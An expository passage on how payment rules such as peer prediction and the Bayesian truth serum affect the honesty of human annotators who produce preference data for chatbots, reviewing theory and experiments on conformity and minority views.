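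Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, found a larger difference between people's own ratings and their guesses about others. They asked 751 Americans to rate what someone does in one of two games. In the first, the person has $10 and can give some of it to a stranger. In the second, each has $5, and the person can give money or take it. Both games can end with the same division, but people think worse of someone who gets there by taking. When the person ended up with more than the stranger, those who gave their own ratings rated taking 0.43 points lower than keeping, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those who guessed others' ratings under the Krupka–Weber method, the difference was 0.22.

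The bonus made no detectable difference. Asking people to match others seems to have blunted their ratings whether or not they were paid for matching, possibly because those unsure of others' views relied on the amounts of money involved. Even the "own" ratings were not purely personal, since the question was about what is socially appropriate. A question about participants' private morals might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

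Paying people to match the most common answer has changed their ratings in at least one situation. In *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026) had people transcribe strings of characters and told them whether they had done better or worse than someone else. The participants then rated how appropriate it was to give a bonus to whoever did better. All were told to match the most common rating, but only some earned £1 for doing so. Without the £1, people who stood to lose from the bonus gave it an average rating of 0.63, and those who stood to gain gave it 0.71. With the £1, both groups averaged 0.67. Paying for matches removed a small self-serving bias, which helps if the aim is to measure the norm.

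In another of their experiments, 1,105 people rated a company that raised the price of a drug after demand increased. Fallucchi and colleagues had predicted that the bonus would make people more tolerant of profit-seeking, but the average rating fell from −0.79 to −0.87, and the ratings became less spread out. Most people gave the company the lowest rating even without the bonus, so the bonus may have drawn some of the others towards the answer they expected to be most common. The shift was small and this explanation was made after the fact, but the pattern is consistent with conformity.

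These experiments mostly used situations with a recognisable norm, where we would expect little distortion anyway from the 70–30 arithmetic. They provide much less evidence about comparisons where people know that opinion is divided. Most also did not test whether the answers people give when paid to match others differ from their private moral opinions, which is what matters for preference data.

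Researchers who want both a norm and people's own views can ask for them separately. In what Görges and Nosenzo call opinion matching, one group gives its opinions with no reward for particular answers, and a second group earns money by guessing the first group's most common answer. People in the first group may still adjust their answers to look good. But an employer who used this method for the Christmas request would at least know which answers were preferences and which were predictions.

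### When agreement is the aim

Developers often have good reasons to want conformity. A company that has decided its chatbot must never help users stalk someone needs annotators to recognise which replies break that rule, not to give their own opinions of stalking. It is reasonable to pay them for identifying those replies correctly.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, name the two kinds of project. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to apply their own beliefs, so the data work like a survey. Prescriptive annotation has them apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out. Disagreement in a prescriptive project shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the employer should find out which. In a descriptive project it may be a real difference of opinion, so agreement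 doesn't measure how well annotators have done their job.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What annotators were given | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
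| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators with detailed guidelines reached the agreement that an employer might otherwise try to buy with a bonus for matching answers. Annotators given only the short definition did not, even though they were asked to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. They seem to have kept applying their own views. If an employer paid them a bonus for matching, agreement would probably rise, but they would be guessing each other's answers instead of applying a policy.

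So paying annotators to agree suits questions that the written policy settles. A rule against helping users deceive named individuals settles the Christmas request in favour of A, and an annotator who picks B has made a mistake, whatever they think of white lies. A vague instruction such as Project Lily's "appropriately warm" does not settle the request, so a penalty for disagreement would only punish annotators for guessing wrong.

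Even when the policy is clear, a bonus for matching a random colleague rewards misreading a clause if 60% of annotators misread it the same way. Checking labels against answers from the people who wrote the policy avoids this, provided those answers follow from the text. Employers could test whether they do by having annotators record the guideline behind each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends. If annotators cannot point to a rule that decides an item, the policy has a gap, and the employer should not dock anyone's pay for it.

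The InstructGPT project mixed prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Its prescriptive instructions told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in most of the final evaluations. The earlier priority arguably favours the cover story and the later one the honest message, so the recorded preference could change without anyone changing their mind about lying. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the researchers used a descriptive question instead, telling annotators to choose the output they would rather receive. They had hired these annotators partly for agreeing with them.

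## Can a payment rule make the honest answer the best-paid one?

Paying annotators to match one another fails on the Christmas request because the more popular reply earns more, whatever an individual thinks of it. Since 2004, economists and computer scientists have designed rules, called peer prediction, that also compare people's answers but adjust the reward so that someone with an unpopular view can earn the most by reporting it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 of these rules. They mostly rely on the idea that a person's own view is evidence about what other people think.

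### Why a person's own view is evidence

Suppose annotators have only a vague idea of how others will judge the request, as if each had heard the same four opinions, one for the honest message (A) and three for the cover story (B). Before reading the replies, they would expect 25% of people to prefer A. An annotator who reads them and prefers A counts her own opinion as a fifth, so she now expects two in five people, or 40%, to prefer A. An annotator who prefers B expects one in five, or 20%, to prefer A.

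Both groups still expect B to win, so a bonus for matching would lead A's supporters to report B. But the two groups disagree by 20 percentage points about how popular A is, and a payment rule can use that difference. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) distinguishes self-dominant beliefs, where people think their own answer is the most common, from self-predicting beliefs, where people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do. A bonus for matching encourages honest answers only if beliefs are self-dominant, and the annotators here have only self-predicting ones.

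The peer truth serum pays people when their answer matches a peer's, and it pays more for a match on a rarer answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives the payment for a match as one divided by the share of people expected to give that answer. If 25% are expected to answer A and 75% B, a match on A pays $4 and a match on B pays $1.33.

| Annotator's view | Expected pay for reporting A | Expected pay for reporting B |
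|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 40% of $4 = $1.60 | 60% of $1.33 = $0.80 |
| Prefers B | 20% of $4 = $0.80 | 80% of $1.33 = $1.07 |

Honesty now pays best for both, although A's supporters still think they are in the minority.

The original peer prediction rule, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, treats each answer as a forecast. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, explain how it works. The employer has to know what supporters of each reply expect, here 40% and 20%. When an annotator reports A, the employer enters a forecast on her behalf that another annotator will report A with probability 0.4. When she reports B, the forecast is 0.2. The employer then pays her according to a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the highest expected score when they state the probability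 they believe. Under the Brier rule, someone who believes the probability is $p$ and forecasts $q$ expects

$$1 - 2(p - 2pq + q^2),$$

which is largest when $q = p$. A's supporters expect 0.52 for reporting A and 0.44 for reporting B. B's supporters expect 0.68 for reporting B and 0.60 for reporting A. A false report amounts to betting on a forecast that the annotator doesn't believe.

### What a truthful equilibrium promises

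Both rules have a truthful equilibrium, meaning that each person expects to earn most by answering honestly if everyone else does too. The rules don't guarantee this when others answer dishonestly, and other patterns of behaviour may be just as stable and pay better.

Under the Brier rule, annotators earn more if they all report B without reading anything (0.92 each) than if they all answer honestly (0.64 on average). Anyone who switches from B to A gets only 0.68, so reporting B is an uninformative equilibrium. The peer truth serum has a similar weakness if the employer fixes the expected shares in advance. Annotators who all report A then earn $4 each, while honest ones earn $1.20 on average.

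Kong and colleagues show that, for questions with two possible answers, an employer can choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium. But the employer must still know what annotators expect. Without that knowledge, one rival equilibrium remains, in which everyone swaps the labels. Kong and Schoenebeck prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) that, for a large class of rules, honesty cannot pay strictly more than this swap. If all of A's supporters report B and all of B's supporters report A, the pattern of agreement stays the same. The swap would reverse the data, but annotators would have to coordinate to do it, so it seems a smaller practical danger than everyone clicking the same button.

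The theory also barely covers how people would reach the honest equilibrium. Feng, Yu and Chen point out in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) that equilibrium is a static concept, and that the guarantees assume people are fully rational and update their beliefs by the laws of probability. Lehmann adds that respondents in these models care only about the reward, not about what happens to their answers. Most of the rules reward people for reporting whatever view they have, even if it is a snap judgment.

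### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (BTS), published in 2004, does not require the employer to know what people expect, because it asks them. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for respondent $r$, who gives answer $k$, is

$$u_r = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_{rj}}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

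Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of respondents who gave answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The respondent's own prediction for answer $j$ is $y_{rj}$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so it rewards accuracy.

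If 40% of a panel choose A and 60% choose B, and the collective predictions were 25% and 75%, everyone who chose A earns $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$ from the first term and everyone who chose B earns $\ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$. The minority view pays better because it was more common than predicted.

A person deciding what to report doesn't know these figures yet, but she can guess from her own view which way they are likely to go. Someone who prefers A thinks A is more popular than B's supporters believe, so she expects their predictions of A's popularity to be too low. We can calculate the effect for the annotators whose impressions rest on four opinions if we model their uncertainty with a beta distribution, the usual choice for this kind of impression. A's supporters expect 0.25 from the first term for reporting A and −0.25 for reporting B. B's supporters expect 0.03 for reporting B and −0.61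 for reporting A.

This reasoning requires everyone to start from the same information and differ only in their own view. Members of a small religious community may know that they make up 5% of the panel, while everyone else guesses 15%. A member who honestly reports the community's distinctive view then earns $\ln(0.05/0.15) = -1.10$, but would earn $\ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.11$ by reporting the other view. Honest members of a minority are paid well when outsiders underestimate the minority's size and badly when outsiders overestimate it.

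BTS also needs many respondents per question. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) notes that its guarantees hold only as the number of respondents grows without limit. Hiring large groups is too expensive for a project that assigns three or four annotators to each comparison. A later version, robust BTS, works with small groups, but everyone can earn the maximum payment by giving the same answer.

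People may find it easier to bet than to state percentages. Baillon (2017), in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, proposes a market in an asset whose value is the share of people who answer yes to a question, such as whether A is the better reply. After everyone has answered, a computer draws a random price. People who said yes may buy at that price and people who said no may sell, and the organiser takes the other side of every trade. If those who prefer A value the asset at 0.40 and those who prefer B value it at 0.20, they trade whenever the price falls between the two. At such a price, only people who answered honestly can make a trade they expect to profit from. If everyone gave the same answer, there would be only buyers or only sellers, and the organiser would cancel all trades. So there is no equilibrium in which people take part and all give the same answer.

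The expected profit from honesty in this market is

$$\frac{(\omega_1 - \omega_0)^2}{2},$$

where $\omega_1$ and $\omega_0$ are the shares that people who would truthfully say yes and no expect. With an asset worth $10 times the share, the annotators in the example expect to earn 20 cents. If their own view moved their expectation by only five points instead of 20, they would earn just over one cent. The less a person's view reveals about other people's, the less an employer can pay for honesty without raising the stakes.

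### Subtracting the agreement that needs no reading

An annotator usually judges many items, and the other answers help to distinguish agreement that comes from reading from agreement that comes from habit. Dasgupta and Ghosh pay annotator $i$ for item $j$ according to

$$R_{ij} = A_{ij} - B_{ij}.$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if the annotator gives the same answer as a randomly assigned peer, and 0 otherwise. $B_{ij}$ is the rate at which the two would agree if they answered at random with their usual frequencies. The employer estimates it from other items that only one of them has judged. If the annotator says "harmful" on a share $h_i$ of those items and the peer on a share $h_r$, then

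$$B_{ij} = h_i h_r + (1-h_i)(1-h_r).$$

Suppose two honest annotators each say "harmful" half the time and agree on 80% of the items they share. They would agree on 50% by chance, so they score $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ per item on average. If both always say "harmful", they agree on every item, but their expected agreement by chance is also 100%, so they score $1 - 1 = 0$. They also score 0 on average if they answer by flipping coins.

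The employer pays an amount per point that is large enough to cover the annotator's effort. If reading an item properly takes time that the annotator values at 50 cents, each point must be worth at least $1.67. This amount rises when one answer is rare. When items are split evenly between harmful and harmless, annotators who agree on 80% of them are each right about 89% of the time. If they are just as accurate but only 5% of items are harmful, the average score falls from 0.3 to about 0.06, and each point must be worth almost $9. Many safety datasets might look like this, since most of what people ask chatbots is harmless.

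Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under their payment rule, working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if annotators differ in ability and use different strategies on different items. If each item has a small chance of going to a trusted annotator who reports honestly, working hard and reporting honestly is essentially the only equilibrium.

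The proof assumes that every item has a hidden correct answer, that careful annotators find it at least half the time, and that effort is the only way to learn anything about an item. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, mention a known problem with the last assumption. Graders could base their marks on the first word of each essay and agree without reading further. Similarly, annotators who called every long reply harmful and every short one harmless would always agree. If half the replies were long, they would score $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, more than the 0.3 that honest readers earn. Annotators who all consulted the same chatbot could do just as well.

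### A rule for comparisons between replies

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats items as interchangeable until someone reads them, but the comparisons in preference data are linked. Someone who prefers A to C and C to B will probably prefer A to B. Chen, Feng and Yu use these links to design a payment rule in *Carrot and Stick* (2024).

Suppose the chatbot has written a third reply to the Christmas request, C, which suggests telling the mother that he isn't coming, without giving a reason. Maria compares A with B, Tom compares C with B, and Lena compares C with A. Each report, $s$, is $+1$ for the reply named first and $-1$ for the other. Maria's pay is

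$$M = s_{\text{Maria}}\, s_{\text{Tom}} - s_{\text{Maria}}\, s_{\text{Lena}}.$$

If Maria reports that reply A is better than reply B, she earns 2 when Tom prefers C to B and Lena prefers A to C. She loses 2 when they both have the opposite preference, and otherwise gets nothing. Adding a constant to every payment ensures that nobody has to pay. The rule works because Maria's preference suggests that A is a good reply and B a poor one, so C should do better against B than against A.

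The rule relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if more than half of people prefer A to C, and more than half prefer C to B, then the majority who prefer A to B must be larger than either of the other two. For example, if 60% prefer A to C and 70% prefer C to B, more than 70% must prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry formula used in reward models satisfies this condition and would predict 78% in this example. The assumption is therefore weaker than one developers already make when they train on the data.

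Chen and colleagues also assume that nobody knows in advance which reply is likely to be more popular, and that the probabilities don't depend on who is judging. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers, which pays the same. People who click without reading average zero. Annotators don't have to make predictions, and each needs to compare only one pair. The employer may have to buy extra comparisons to complete the sets of three, in the worst case six times as many.

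Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of people would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, against about 50% if everyone had answered at random. To limit disagreement, the main test used 249 women aged 30 to 49, most of whom had grown up in the same parts of Japan. The rule also did well in further tests with more varied groups. But they compared honest answers only with random ones, not with answers that imitate the majority, so the tests don't show whether people with unusual tastes would have earned more by hiding them.

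### When people know that they are in the minority

Imagine that annotators belong to two camps. One camp ranks the replies A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A. Maria is in the camp that likes A, and she doesn't know which camp is larger. Because her own view is evidence, she thinks that about 60% of people share it. She therefore expects Tom's report to match hers with probability 0.6 and Lena's with probability 0.4, and honesty earns her

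$$2(0.6 - 0.4) = +0.4.$$

Now suppose she learns that her camp makes up only 40% of the annotators. The probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6, so reporting honestly earns her $2(0.4 - 0.6) = -0.4$, while reporting that B is better earns her $+0.4$. Her opinion of the replies hasn't changed, but the rule now pays her to misreport it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying their assumption that people are similar is reasonable for quality ratings of chatbot outputs but may not hold for political opinions. Their example is a buyer who loves new technology but whose pay depends on two people who prefer cheap, familiar phones.

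The table compares the expected pay of the two camps when everyone knows the split is 60–40. For Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, it assumes the camps disagree on every item and each says "harmful" half the time.

| Payment rule | Majority, honest | Minority, honest | Minority, reporting the majority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for matching a peer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
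| BTS, first term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Once everyone knows how opinion is split, people in the minority neither gain nor lose by answering honestly under the peer truth serum and BTS. Maria can no longer learn anything new about other people from her own view, so these rules have no evidence to reward and work no better than a flat fee. The rules of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Chen and colleagues measure whether a person's answers move with other people's. A dissenter's answers move against them, so for her these rules are as bad as a bonus for matching.

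Real camps agree about most things, which makes the problem smaller but harder to notice. Suppose two camps, with 70% and 30% of the annotators, disagree on a fifth of the items. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest member of the smaller camp scores 0.36 per item, which wouldn't suggest a problem. If she can recognise the contested items and gives the larger camp's answer on those alone, she scores 0.44. Her employer would see her agreement with other annotators improve, but would lose her opinion on the items where it differed from the majority's.

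Most people know roughly how their views on long-running disputes about abortion or religion compare with other people's, but they are less likely to know how others judge the wording of a chatbot's refusal. Baillon writes that Bayesian markets suit questions that respondents have never asked themselves or their relatives. By that standard, peer prediction is most promising for new and narrow moral questions. Even on those questions, annotators may not stay ignorant of what others think, because someone who earns a bonus on every strict answer and none on lenient ones will learn which view is more common.

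*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to training and evaluating language models. It calls the assumption that participants share starting beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use, and proves that the method works when those beliefs differ if the pool of participants is large and diverse. This helps if annotators have different vague impressions of public opinion, but it doesn't restore the incentive to answer honestly when everyone already knows how opinion is split, because one more opinion then adds no information.

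A more direct remedy would be to compare people with others who think like them. Chen and colleagues' second rule, for social networks, pays people for matching a friend and penalises them for matching someone who isn't a friend. If 80% of Maria's friends share her view but only 40% of other people do, she earns $2(0.8 - 0.4) = +0.8$ by answering honestly, even though she is in the minority. An employer who doesn't know which annotators are friends could group them by a questionnaire about their values instead. Annotators would then have a reason to give the answer typical of their group, and someone who disagreed with her group would again earn more by hiding her view.

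### Opinions that fall near the line

Most of the theory assumes that annotators see a reply as either harmful or harmless, but people usually have a finer sense of how harmful it is. Frongillo and colleagues study what happens when annotators have to reduce that sense to one of two answers.

In the main example, each annotator's impression is a number that combines something everyone perceives with individual noise. The average impression is zero, and the employer tells annotators to report "high" for anything above 0.1. An annotator with an impression of 0.11 should therefore say "high". But because the average is zero, she expects a peer's impression to be closer to zero than her own, and she gives the peer only a 48% chance of being above the threshold. If she is paid for matching the peer's report, she expects to earn more by saying "low". When annotators like her switch to "low", the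 effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13. Those just above the new threshold then have the same reason to switch, and this continues until everyone says "low".

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does better, because the line annotators draw between harmful and harmless settles at a stable point and their answers remain useful. But in many cases only one such point exists, and it depends on how annotators' impressions are distributed. If the employer's guidelines put the line elsewhere, the payments will pull annotators away from it. Robust BTS has similar problems.

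Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more detail than the employer needs, such as a rating of "low", "medium" or "high", and then converting the answers to two categories. With suitable payments, this gives the employer more choice over where the line between the two categories falls.

### Cutoffs and cautious annotators

All these guarantees concern average pay, so they apply only to people who don't mind risk. Employers also tend to use cutoffs, such as a bonus for the best scores or suspension for the worst. An annotator near a cutoff cares about the chance of crossing it, not about average pay.

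The peer truth serum example shows how this can make lying attractive. A match on A pays $4 and a match on B pays $1.33. An honest annotator has a 10% chance of earning the $4 on a given item, because 25% of annotators prefer A and a peer then agrees 40% of the time. An annotator who always reports A has a 25% chance of earning it. Her average pay is lower, at $1.00 instead of $1.20, but if she needs a high score to keep her job, she may prefer the better chance of earning $4.

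Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, stochastically dominant truthfulness. For every possible score $t$, honesty must give at least as good a chance of reaching $t$ as any other strategy $\theta$:

$$\Pr\big(S(\text{honest}) \ge t\big) \ge \Pr\big(S(\theta) \ge t\big).$$

Anyone who prefers more money to less should then be honest, however cautious they are and wherever the employer sets the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues found no existing peer prediction rule that meets this standard without strong assumptions about people's views.

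A lottery can give people a reason to maximise their average score under any rule with bounded scores. The employer offers one fixed prize and converts each person's score into a chance of winning it. The only outcomes are winning and losing, so anyone who wants the prize will maximise their chance of winning, which means maximising their average score. In the example, an honest annotator would win 30% of the time and someone who always reported A would win 25% of the time. With a single draw, many honest annotators would win nothing while some careless ones would win the prize.

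Zhang and colleagues measure this loss using sensitivity, how much the average score rises with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. An employer can recover some of the lost sensitivity by splitting the work into batches and holding a lottery for each. For questions with two answers, they also propose enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many of each answer count towards the score. If the quota is 50 "harmful" out of 100 and an annotator reports 60, the software randomly switches ten of them to the other answer before comparing her answers with a peer's. Annotators therefore gain nothing by reporting the popular answer too often. Enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the rules that meet the standard, but it still requires self-predicting beliefs, which members of a known minority don't have.

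### A model built for RLHF

*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, presented by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan at a 2025 workshop, models both comparisons and annotators' effort. Chen and colleagues had designed their rule for comparisons without modelling effort, and Dasgupta and Ghosh had included effort but not comparisons. In the new model, annotators choose how hard to work and whether to report honestly, and the assumptions about their preferences mirror those of reward modelling.

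Manyika and colleagues define three properties that a payment rule should have, which concern uninformative equilibria, honest reporting and effort. They propose a family of rules, Acyclic Peer Agreement, and hope to prove that it has all three. Even a complete proof might not help Maria, because standard reward modelling gives each reply a single score for everyone and so cannot represent two camps that rank the same replies in opposite orders.

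## Do truth-rewarding payment rules work on real people?

In theory, a peer prediction rule makes honesty pay best as long as other people are honest too. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues reported the first controlled online experiment on whether people choose to be honest under such a rule. They recruited 3,533 workers from Mechanical Turk, including those in a pilot, and 1,988 played in the main experiment.

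The researchers turned the rule into a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house, where each child secretly receives M&M's or gummy bears. Half of the houses give out M&M's 20% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, but the children don't know which kind they are visiting. A child who gets M&M's therefore has some reason to think the others got them too. A clown asks each child which candy they received and pays them by comparing their answer with another child's. The candy represents an annotator's opinion, and the clown represents the employer, who cannot check it.

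| Player's claim | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the other players are honest, a player with M&M's expects 92 cents for telling the truth and 67 cents for lying, while a player with gummy bears expects 90 cents and 57 cents. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays each player 91 cents a round on average. But if all the players claim gummy bears, whatever they received, they earn $1.20 each, and if they all claim M&M's, they earn $1.50 each.

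Groups of three played 20 rounds with the same partners. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. A third of the players claimed M&M's in every round, and another third switched to that strategy during the game. The share of games in which all three players claimed M&M's regardless of their candy rose from 8% to about 46%. About 15% of players stayed honest throughout.

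One player who makes the same claim every time is enough to push the other two toward lying. The software compares each player's claim with that of one of the other two, chosen at random. If one of them always claims M&M's and the other is honest, a player holding gummy bears would earn an average of 60 cents by telling the truth and $1.04 by lying.

Gao and colleagues then tried rules that made coordination harder or less rewarding.

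| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule above | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| $1.50 for matching one player, 10 cents otherwise | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Three peers, identical claims unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% | None |
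| Three peers, identical claims badly paid | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The rules with three peers stopped players from all making the same claim but didn't make them honest. When identical claims were unstable, more than half the players chose their claims almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do.

People were most honest when their pay didn't depend on what they reported. Gao and colleagues paid 411 people a flat 90 cents a round to play alone, and two-thirds of them reported their candy truthfully in every round. A payment table may prompt people to look for an answer that pays more than the truthful one.

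The game, however, made lying unusually easy. The instructions said that players could claim either candy, and telling the truth took no more effort than lying. Annotators may care about a moral judgment and dislike misreporting it. They also have to read before they can judge, so flat pay might lead more of them to skim than it led candy players to lie. An employer could also compare each answer with a different stranger's and hide the other answers, which should slow coordination. Gao and colleagues propose random rematching as a next step.

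### Claiming to recognise things that don't exist

Gao and colleagues could measure honesty because they had handed out the candy themselves. In most surveys, researchers don't know the honest answers. They can see that a payment rule changed what people said, or that people spent longer on the questions, but they can't tell whether anyone became more honest.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, avoided this problem by asking people whether they recognised products, people and terms, a third of which did not exist. They tested Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which rewards surprisingly common answers.

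In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, 117 students judged 60 items each. Some earned a flat 25 cents per item, while others earned an amount based on their BTS score, which they saw after each item. Some students in both groups also earned an extra 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

| Payment | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed |
|---|---|---|
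| Flat fee | 58% | 24% |
| Flat fee, plus 25 cents per claim | 77% | 55% |
| BTS | 54% | 13% |
| BTS, plus 25 cents per claim | 56% | 16% |

Bayesian truth serum (BTS) cut false claims by almost half when people had no incentive to lie, and by about 70% when they were paid for false claims. Claims about real items stayed close to their level under a flat fee, so people were not just saying no to everything.

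Some of this improvement may come from people reading more carefully rather than answering more honestly. A person who ticks an invented name may be showing off or may not have read it properly, and Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. In another of their experiments, with 133 people, those on BTS took 55 seconds longer over a questionnaire that took the others about six and a half minutes. Careful, honest people can still make mistakes. More than half of the people on BTS still claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because they were thinking of "interjection".

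Weaver and Prelec also compared BTS with a solemn oath, which costs nothing. One group signed a promise to tell the truth and earned a flat fee, while the other earned BTS payments. Both also received 15 cents for each item they claimed. Across the 70 participants, the oath group claimed 52% of the invented items and the BTS group claimed 21%. The experiment had no control group without an oath or BTS, so it cannot show that the oath was useless. Jacquemet and colleagues found in 2009 that an oath did help, but their participants had no financial reason to lie.

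The experiment closest to a value judgment was a vote on whether every participant should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. In the real vote, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% in a hypothetical one. This gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real is called hypothetical bias. Adding BTS to the hypothetical vote brought support down to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with BTS beforehand.

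BTS could have left much of the bias in place, even though it appeared to remove all of it. Only 114 people voted, fewer than 30 per group on average, so the margin of error on the difference between any two groups is about 26 percentage points. Also, only the BTS groups had to predict how others would vote, and thinking about that might have made people more realistic without any payment.

### Confessions, coins and dice

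Gao and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment designed to evaluate this kind of incentive, a 2012 survey about questionable research practices. One of the survey's three researchers had invented BTS. They invited 5,964 academic psychologists, and 2,155 responded anonymously. In one group, the size of a donation to charity depended on respondents' BTS scores. In the other, the researchers simply promised a donation for each respondent.

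BTS made little difference to admission rates for most of the ten practices. But the share of psychologists who admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5% with BTS, and the share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but so few people admitted it that the difference could be due to chance.

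Nobody knows the true rates, but psychologists have little reason to confess to things they haven't done. The extra admissions therefore probably reflect more honesty, unless some respondents guessed that the scoring favoured confessions. This reasoning is harder to apply to moral judgments, because it is often unclear which answer a dishonest person would give.

Coin flips make dishonesty measurable in a large group, because honest people would report about 50% tails on average. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 people on Mechanical Turk to report the results of five coin flips and paid them a cent for each head. In the control group, 43% of the reported flips were tails. The other group was told that an algorithm would score how truthful they were and that the top third would earn 50 cents, and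 47% of their reported flips were tails. Bayesian truth serum therefore removed a little over half of the bias. Raising the control group's pay to match did not make its reports more honest.

In a similar experiment with dice and 3,007 people, BTS scoring also brought reports closer to the honest pattern, but not all the way. Some participants could see the current BTS score for each possible answer, while others knew only that an algorithm would score them. The dice results reported by the two groups did not differ significantly, so most of the effect seems to have come from telling people they would be scored.

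The theory behind BTS also hardly applies to coin flips, because one person's flip gives no information about anyone else's. Frank and colleagues did find that people who reported more heads expected others to report more heads, perhaps because those who cheated expected others to cheat too.

Frank and colleagues also asked 1,904 people to choose their own pay, from 10 cents to $1, for answering 20 questions about state capitals. BTS changed the amounts they chose, but no one knows what honest people would have asked for, so we can't tell whether it made the answers more honest.

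### Opinions that nobody is paid to hide

Annotators comparing two replies usually aren't paid for each lie they tell. Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) has made much less difference on ordinary opinion questions, where people have less reason to lie.

*Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) tested Bayesian truth serum (BTS) in a large survey on health and well-being. With ordinary questions, the data were good and BTS had no effect. The study then added default answers, which can bias the responses of people who don't bother to change them. BTS led people to put more effort into the well-being questions and reduced the bias from the defaults, but it made no difference to the health questions. Annotation software that displays an AI model's suggested verdict creates something like a default, so BTS might help there if the well-being result carries over to judgments about chatbots.

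The most direct evidence on moral questions comes from a set of seven items that researchers have tested twice. The items include questions about whether torture can be permissible, when a person is morally responsible and what makes a statement true. In 2021, Schoenegger reported that answers under BTS differed significantly from a control group's on four of the seven items, but not on the questions about torture and moral responsibility.

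In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat the result in 2022 with 706 people in Britain. Their study was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the methods before data collection. The researchers found no significant difference between BTS and a fixed payment on any of the seven items.

The earlier result was already fragile. The main test in 2021 treated the control group's answers as the exact distribution to expect, although they came from a limited sample. With two groups of similar size, this roughly doubles the test statistic that chance alone would produce. A test that allowed for chance in both groups found a difference on only two items. The answers also moved towards the middle of the scale on one question and towards the ends on others, so even if BTS did change them, the results don't show that it made them more honest.

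The failed replication does not rule out a small effect. *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum as an incentive-compatible design* (Ostojic, 2022), the published review, relays a statistical reviewer's objection that the experiment was too small to detect every effect of interest. The reviewer pointed out that the average difference, 0.09 on a measure called Cramér's V, was close to the 0.1 the experiment was designed to detect. Schoenegger and Verheyen agreed to reserve judgment on whether researchers should use the Bayesian Truth Serum.

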